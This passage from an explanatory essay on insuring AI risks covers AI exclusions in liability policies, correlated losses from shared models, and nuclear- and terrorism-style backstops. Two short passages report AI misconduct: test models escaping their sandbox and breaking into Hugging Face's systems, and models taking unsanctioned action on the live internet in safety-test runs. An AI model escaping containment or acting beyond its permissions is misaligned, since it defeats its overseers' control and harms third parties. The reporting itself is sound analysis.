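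The history of cyber insurance suggests that verified controls will matter more over time. Insurers used to ask applicants whether they had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Proeve says many applicants ticked "yes" without having set it up properly, and insurers started checking only because of the wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. An insurer could check the retailer's gate by attempting a $501 refund. Proeve adds that insurers sometimes prefer not to check, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing about it may be liable.

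### Does this insurance make AI systems safer?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that insurers are unlikely to price AI liability cover in a way that makes companies reduce the risk. Their evidence comes largely from cyber insurance, where insurers relied on questionnaires for years and did little to improve security. Insurers sometimes made it harder for policyholders to learn from a breach, because the lawyers they supplied could stop outside investigators from sharing findings with the policyholder, in case the findings became evidence of negligence.

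Cristian Trout answers them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), a post on the Institute for Law and AI's blog. He accepts that this happened but points to insurers that did better. Fire insurers encouraged brick construction in eighteenth-century Philadelphia. Motor insurers paid for crash-safety ratings and lobbied for airbags, and deaths per mile fell by 90% over the twentieth century. After American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, insurers sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Serious incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit if policymakers gave insurers a larger role, although he finished the underlying research before he joined and AIUC didn't fund it.

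These examples show that insurers can help, but not how much of each improvement they caused. American motor insurers' best-known crash-test ratings, from the IIHS, began in 1995, after most of the fall in deaths per mile. Better roads, seat belt laws and emergency medicine account for part of that fall. Nuclear plants had a strict government regulator as well as insurers.

Brick walls protect the neighbours as well as the owner from fire, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from both. An insurer that covers a thousand retailers would also gain if the developer of their shared model fixed a fault. But the developer usually isn't its customer, so the insurer can't make the repair a condition of cover. It can only charge the retailers more or steer them to another model.

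Trout's better reply on cyber insurance is that insurers now scan policyholders' systems continuously and require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. He also argues that crude prices can help. If an insurer charged the retailer 3 cents per conversation regardless of its precautions, the retailer would have no new reason to install a gate, but it would have a small reason to use the agent less. This would reduce risky use without making any single conversation safer.

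A performance threshold gives the seller a stronger incentive, but only to improve what it measures. A fraud detector could meet a promise to catch 98% of fraud by blocking every suspicious payment, including many honest ones. The policy would never pay out, and the harm would fall on customers whose cards were blocked. A limit on false alarms would fix this, but the buyer would have to ask for one.

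Guarantees can also make buyers less careful. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, describes how insurers guaranteed complex mortgage products that they could not properly assess before the 2008 financial crisis. The guarantees made the products look safer, and investors bought more of them. Munich Re, by contrast, tests each model before insuring it, but its suggestion that insurance can replace a buyer's trial carries some of the same danger.

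Trout and the sceptics agree that insurers won't do enough without government help. Trout wants clearer liability and more transparency. For catastrophic risks, he proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Its members would pay for one another's disasters, so they would have a reason to inspect one another. Nuclear operators accepted such an arrangement partly because American law requires them to carry insurance. AI developers have no such obligation, and the largest could insure themselves.

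## Shared failures, missing information and the exclusion of AI from policies

Specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, but most businesses rely on ordinary liability policies that do not mention AI. These policies may still pay for AI losses because they do not exclude them, which is known as silent cover. Since 2025, many large American insurers have asked regulators for permission to end silent cover by excluding AI.

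### The exclusions

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that American insurers can adopt. (It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes engineering standards.) Its three optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures people, damages their property or harms them through what it publishes.

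Form CG 40 47 excludes all of these losses if they arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the harm from publishing, such as defamation. CG 35 08 is for policies that cover only a company's products and completed work. If a customer of the retailer is burned after following the agent's advice about a heater, CG 40 47 would probably exclude the injury, but CG 40 48 would not. A fraud detector that only produces a score is probably outside all three forms.

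The insurer W. R. Berkley went further. Its form PC 51380, for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of pension funds, excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, points out that under this wording a lawyer could strip the defendant of cover merely by mentioning AI in a complaint.

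State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to an April 2026 report in The Information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most. The 80% figure doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover. An insurer with approval may choose not to use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Non-admitted insurers can add exclusions without asking, because states don't approve their wording in advance.

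CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Some insurers did the opposite. In June, the specialist insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product lines. CSIS notes that nobody has a national picture of which losses American businesses can still insure.

### The reasons insurers give

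The Decoder reports that AIG told regulators in Illinois that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims are likely to increase. The total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI was almost eleven times as high in 2025 as in 2021, according to Testudo figures cited by CSIS.

Insurers also say they can't see how their customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market in 2025 and found that underwriters collect little information about AI use, so they rely mostly on opinion. The broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks at all. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has a different concern, that the market can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

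These reasons do not include the randomness in how a language model picks its words. If randomness were the problem, insurers could exempt systems that always give the same output. Berkley's wording excludes those systems too, and it would exclude an agent behind a payment gate with a flawless proof. It also makes no exceptions based on test results.

Insurers may also exclude AI from general policies because they plan to sell AI cover separately. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who advises insurers on AI exclusions, compares the exclusions to the way insurers removed cyber risk from general policies and then sold cover for it as a separate product.

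### Which of Berliner's criteria generative AI fails

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, scored generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria. CSIS reports that one criterion was scored green, five yellow and three red, where red means that the risk violates the criterion under traditional insurance. CSIS is inconsistent about which three are red. Its key judgments list maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry, but its detailed discussion lists average loss instead of loss frequency.

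The Geneva Association's summary, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), singles out excessive maximum losses, large average losses and information asymmetry as difficulties for insurers. The full report treats loss frequency as a temporary difficulty. Data are scarce now, but the report forecasts enough losses in the medium term for insurers to estimate how often they happen.

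Randomness is the criterion closest to the claim that AI's outputs are too uncertain to insure, and it isn't one of the three failures. The Geneva Association still finds it hard to satisfy because AI lacks systematic validation, without which nobody can tell whether its failures occur at random. The Association calls its own scoring subjective and considers older AI systems with narrow tasks relatively insurable, which fits Munich Re's experience with fraud detectors.

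The finding on average loss depends on which losses are counted. CSIS cites Air Canada's C$812 loss, a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and attributes all four to systems that confidently generate false content. But criminals used a deepfake to defraud Arup, the Google figure is only what the plaintiff demands, and the Anthropic case was about copying books. Motor insurance would also look impossible to price if its average included stolen cars and lawsuits against car makers. An insurer that covered only AI agents that handle refunds would face a much narrower range of losses.

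Both kinds of guarantee help reduce information asymmetry, since an insurer can check a test record or a gate for itself. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries and found that firms that had already experienced serious AI incidents were more interested in cover. Some of these firms had presumably just learned what could go wrong, but an insurer that can't tell them from careless firms has to charge both the same.

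CSIS proposes that states license independent bodies to verify AI systems. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five such bodies from July 2027, and their findings will carry weight in court. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS paper. The idea is sensible for insurers as long as the verifiers report how many tests they ran and what they assumed, because a pass alone would give an underwriter little basis for setting a price.

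### Fifty-five threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues coded how each of 26 insurance products and exclusions treats 55 ways AI can cause a loss, which makes 1,430 combinations. They found no public position for 969 of these. Of the other 461, they coded 243 as expressly covered, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. They then sorted the 55 threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
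| Expressly insured | False statements by a model, copyright infringement, performance that declines as data change |
| Silent cover | Staff using AI tools without permission, attacks that run up a customer's computing bill |
| Excluded | Losses from generative AI under the new forms, designs that AI produces for architects and engineers |
| Outside ordinary private insurance | The lethal trifecta, a company's false claims about its own use of AI, one model failing for many customers |

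The last tier mixes old problems with the new one of a shared model, since insurers have never covered deliberate lies.

The coders marked a threat as covered whenever a product page named it, so the count of covered threats is an upper bound. They coded the Verisk forms as excluding three threats, because the public wording directly captures only those, but they expect the forms to exclude much more in practice. Each product counts once, so a specialist's policy with a few hundred customers counts the same as a standard form that any American insurer can adopt.

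A companion paper by Leung's group compared the coding with 3,054 publicly recorded AI incidents. Seven products covered declining performance, which had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. A model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news, and Munich Re has already had a claim of that kind, so the comparison doesn't show that insurers cover the wrong things.

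Leung and colleagues rate false statements as insurable partly because each customer's losses tend to be independent of the others'. If an update makes a popular model worse for everyone on the same day, those losses are no longer independent, and false statements become uninsurable.

### What a shared cause does to a pool

The 1,000 retailers who paid into a common fund in the first section each have a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. Each loss counts as one unit, p is the chance of a loss in a year, n is the number of policies and ρ is the correlation between losses on any two policies. A ρ of 0 means one retailer's loss gives no information about another's, and a ρ of 1 means they always lose together.

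The expected total is n × p = 10 units, whatever ρ is. The variance of a single policy is p(1 − p) = 0.0099. The variance of the total adds up these single variances and then a further ρ × p(1 − p) for every ordered pair of policies, of which there are n(n − 1). So

variance = n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With independent losses, the variance is 9.9 and the standard deviation is about 3.1. With ρ = 0.1, the bracket becomes 100.9, the variance is about 999 and the standard deviation is about 32. The fund still expects to pay $1 million a year, but the standard deviation of its annual payments rises from about $310,000 to about $3.2 million.

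Selling more policies reduces an insurer's relative risk less when losses are correlated than when they are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of total losses stays at more than three times the expected total, however many policies the insurer sells.

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, there can be a small chance that every retailer has a loss in the same year. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a fault in a shared model hits all 1,000 retailers at once, and that in other years about nine have losses of their own. Each retailer's risk is still 1%, and the correlation is almost exactly 0.1. The fund would have a 99% chance of going ten years without the shared event, and until it happened, the fund's records would look like those of an independent pool. The shared event would cost $100 million, a hundred times the annual pure premiums.

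The same correlation could come from a fault that occurs about one year in eleven and affects about 109 retailers, with no losses in the other years. The worst year would then cost about $11 million instead of $100 million. The correlation alone doesn't determine how much capital an insurer needs, so the insurer also has to know how much damage the shared cause could do.

Spreading the policies over several models reduces the problem. If the retailers were split equally among three models whose faults were unrelated, the standard deviation would fall from 32 to about 18, and with 100 unrelated models it would be about 4. But Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an upstream model provider for now. The retailer couldn't recover much from the provider either. OpenAI's standard business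 terms, for example, limit what it owes a customer to the previous twelve months' fees.

### Why testing each policyholder doesn't fix it

Suppose the insurer tests every retailer's agent perfectly and learns that each has exactly a 1% chance of a loss. The results would be the same for the independent pool and the correlated one, because testing each agent on its own doesn't measure whether two retailers' losses tend to happen together.

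The insurer can look for shared weaknesses by giving the same conversations to many retailers' agents. If each agent fails on 1% of the conversations and the failures are unrelated, any two agents will both fail on about 1 in 10,000. If they both fail on 1 in 200, they share a weakness. This test would reveal faults that already exist in the shared model, but a later update from the provider could introduce another.

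A proof can make shared failures worse if it leads many companies to rely on the same system. Suppose that each of 1,000 retailers builds its own payment gate, and each gate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach in a year. The insurer expects one breach a year, with a standard deviation of about one. If the retailers all switch to one proved gate, the chance of failure might fall to 1 in 10,000 a year, but a false assumption in the proof would expose all of them at once. The expected number of breaches falls to 0.1 a year, while the standard deviation rises to about 10. If each retailer's account holds $5 million, a single failure could cost $5 billion.

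Every retailer should prefer the shared gate, which is ten times safer, but an insurer would want to limit how many of that gate's users it covers. The true worst case is probably smaller, because a thief needs time to attack each shop and the developer may repair the gate before the thief reaches them all.

A programming library, verifier or sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain an agent) creates the same exposure when thousands of companies rely on it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the software that controlled its internet connection, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. If many companies used the same software, all of them would have the same flaw, even if each had an excellent test record.

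In July 2024, one faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CSIS cites this example, but it counts against its claim that cyber losses, unlike AI losses, don't automatically spread between companies that run the same software. AI seems to differ from other software mainly in that it has fewer suppliers and more kinds of decisions depend on them.

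### Nuclear accidents and terrorism

Governments have stepped in before when insurers wouldn't cover very large losses alone. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now covers nuclear accidents in two layers. Each nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. For a $5 billion accident, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of about 95 reactors would pay some $47 million for each. The two layers come to around $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about losses beyond it.

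Irish Republican Army bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993 led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism cover in Britain. Insurers and the government set up Pool Re, which collects premiums from its members and can borrow from the Treasury if its money runs out.

The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after reinsurers withdrew following the September 11 attacks. Under the current rules, once the government certifies an attack and insured losses are large enough, an insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would pay $200 million plus a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, although the government can recover money through later surcharges. According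 to CSIS, Trout and colleagues warn that the program works as a subsidy and may have made insurers and their customers less careful.

### Proposals for frontier AI developers

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Because insurers would have their own money at stake, they would inspect the companies, and victims could collect from the insurers.

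The main difficulty is that insurers don't offer enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.3% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster. A law requiring much more would work as a ban, because developers could not comply. Requiring only what the market sells would bring inspections and pay for moderate accidents, which seems worth having, but it would do almost nothing for victims of the disaster Bengio has in mind.

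Trout's proposed mutual for frontier developers could add a layer of industry money. CSIS describes a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. The nuclear pool divides its bills among about 95 reactors. If six AI developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe more than $3 billion, possibly just after an accident had frightened their investors. Six members are also too few for the law of large numbers to make losses predictable. As competitors protecting secrets, they may resist inspection by one another.

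CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses above what the industry covers and activate it in stages. Unless developers pay for the backstop, it has a cost even if it never triggers, contrary to CSIS's argument that it would cost nothing if the AI insurance market develops well because it would never be used. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion loss, a promise to pay everything above $20 billion is worth $80 million a year to developers. It also weakens their reason to avoid the loss, even in years when nothing happens.

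Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that a special scheme is needed. They argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market will grow as it did for cyber risk. Their argument is good for chatbots that misquote refund policies, but much weaker for a single fault that affects thousands of companies, because past claims are poor evidence about an event that hasn't happened.

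A backstop also needs a clear trigger. Nuclear reactors are few and their locations are known, but one AI model can run inside countless businesses, and courts could take years to decide whether a thousand separate losses are one event. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed about $1.4 billion because the insurers said a war exclusion applied. They settled in January 2024.

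Leung and colleagues expect the simplest arrangements to come first, with model providers promising to cover certain customer claims, customers keeping a second model available, and companies setting up mutuals or insurers of their own. They expect reinsurance pools to follow, then catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined event occurs, and finally a government backstop. There are no catastrophe bonds for AI, partly because nobody has found a measurement that tracks insured losses the way wind speed does for hurricanes.

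### The evidence such schemes would need

An insurance pool for AI disasters cannot set its premium by counting past disasters. Showing with 95% confidence that a frontier developer causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 developer-years without a disaster, or 500 years for six developers.

Testers can count smaller events that might lead to a disaster. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs (8%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. A mutual insurer could compare members on such a measure and charge those with worse results more. To estimate the chance of a disaster, it would also need to estimate how often all the later safeguards would fail together, and one flaw may defeat several of them.

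Proofs and hard limits would be more useful as conditions of membership. A mutual could require developers to keep their test systems disconnected from the internet, and have inspectors check the assumptions behind each developer's claim to have done so. This wouldn't help the mutual calculate premiums, but it would give members a reason to trust each other's precautions. A backstop would need logs that developers can't alter, showing which version of a model was running when each loss began, to determine whether its coverage had been triggered.

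To limit shared losses, ordinary insurers need a simpler record that lists the model, gate and sandbox each policyholder uses. If 600 of an insurer's 1,000 retailers depend on one model and each policy limits the whole year's claims to $50,000, failures of that model can cost the insurer at most $30 million a year. The insurer can calculate this maximum without estimating a failure rate or a correlation. It can lower the maximum by covering fewer users of the model or by capping what it pays for any one provider's failure. With a cap of $6 million, 600 retailers that each lost $100,000 would receive $10,000 apiece.
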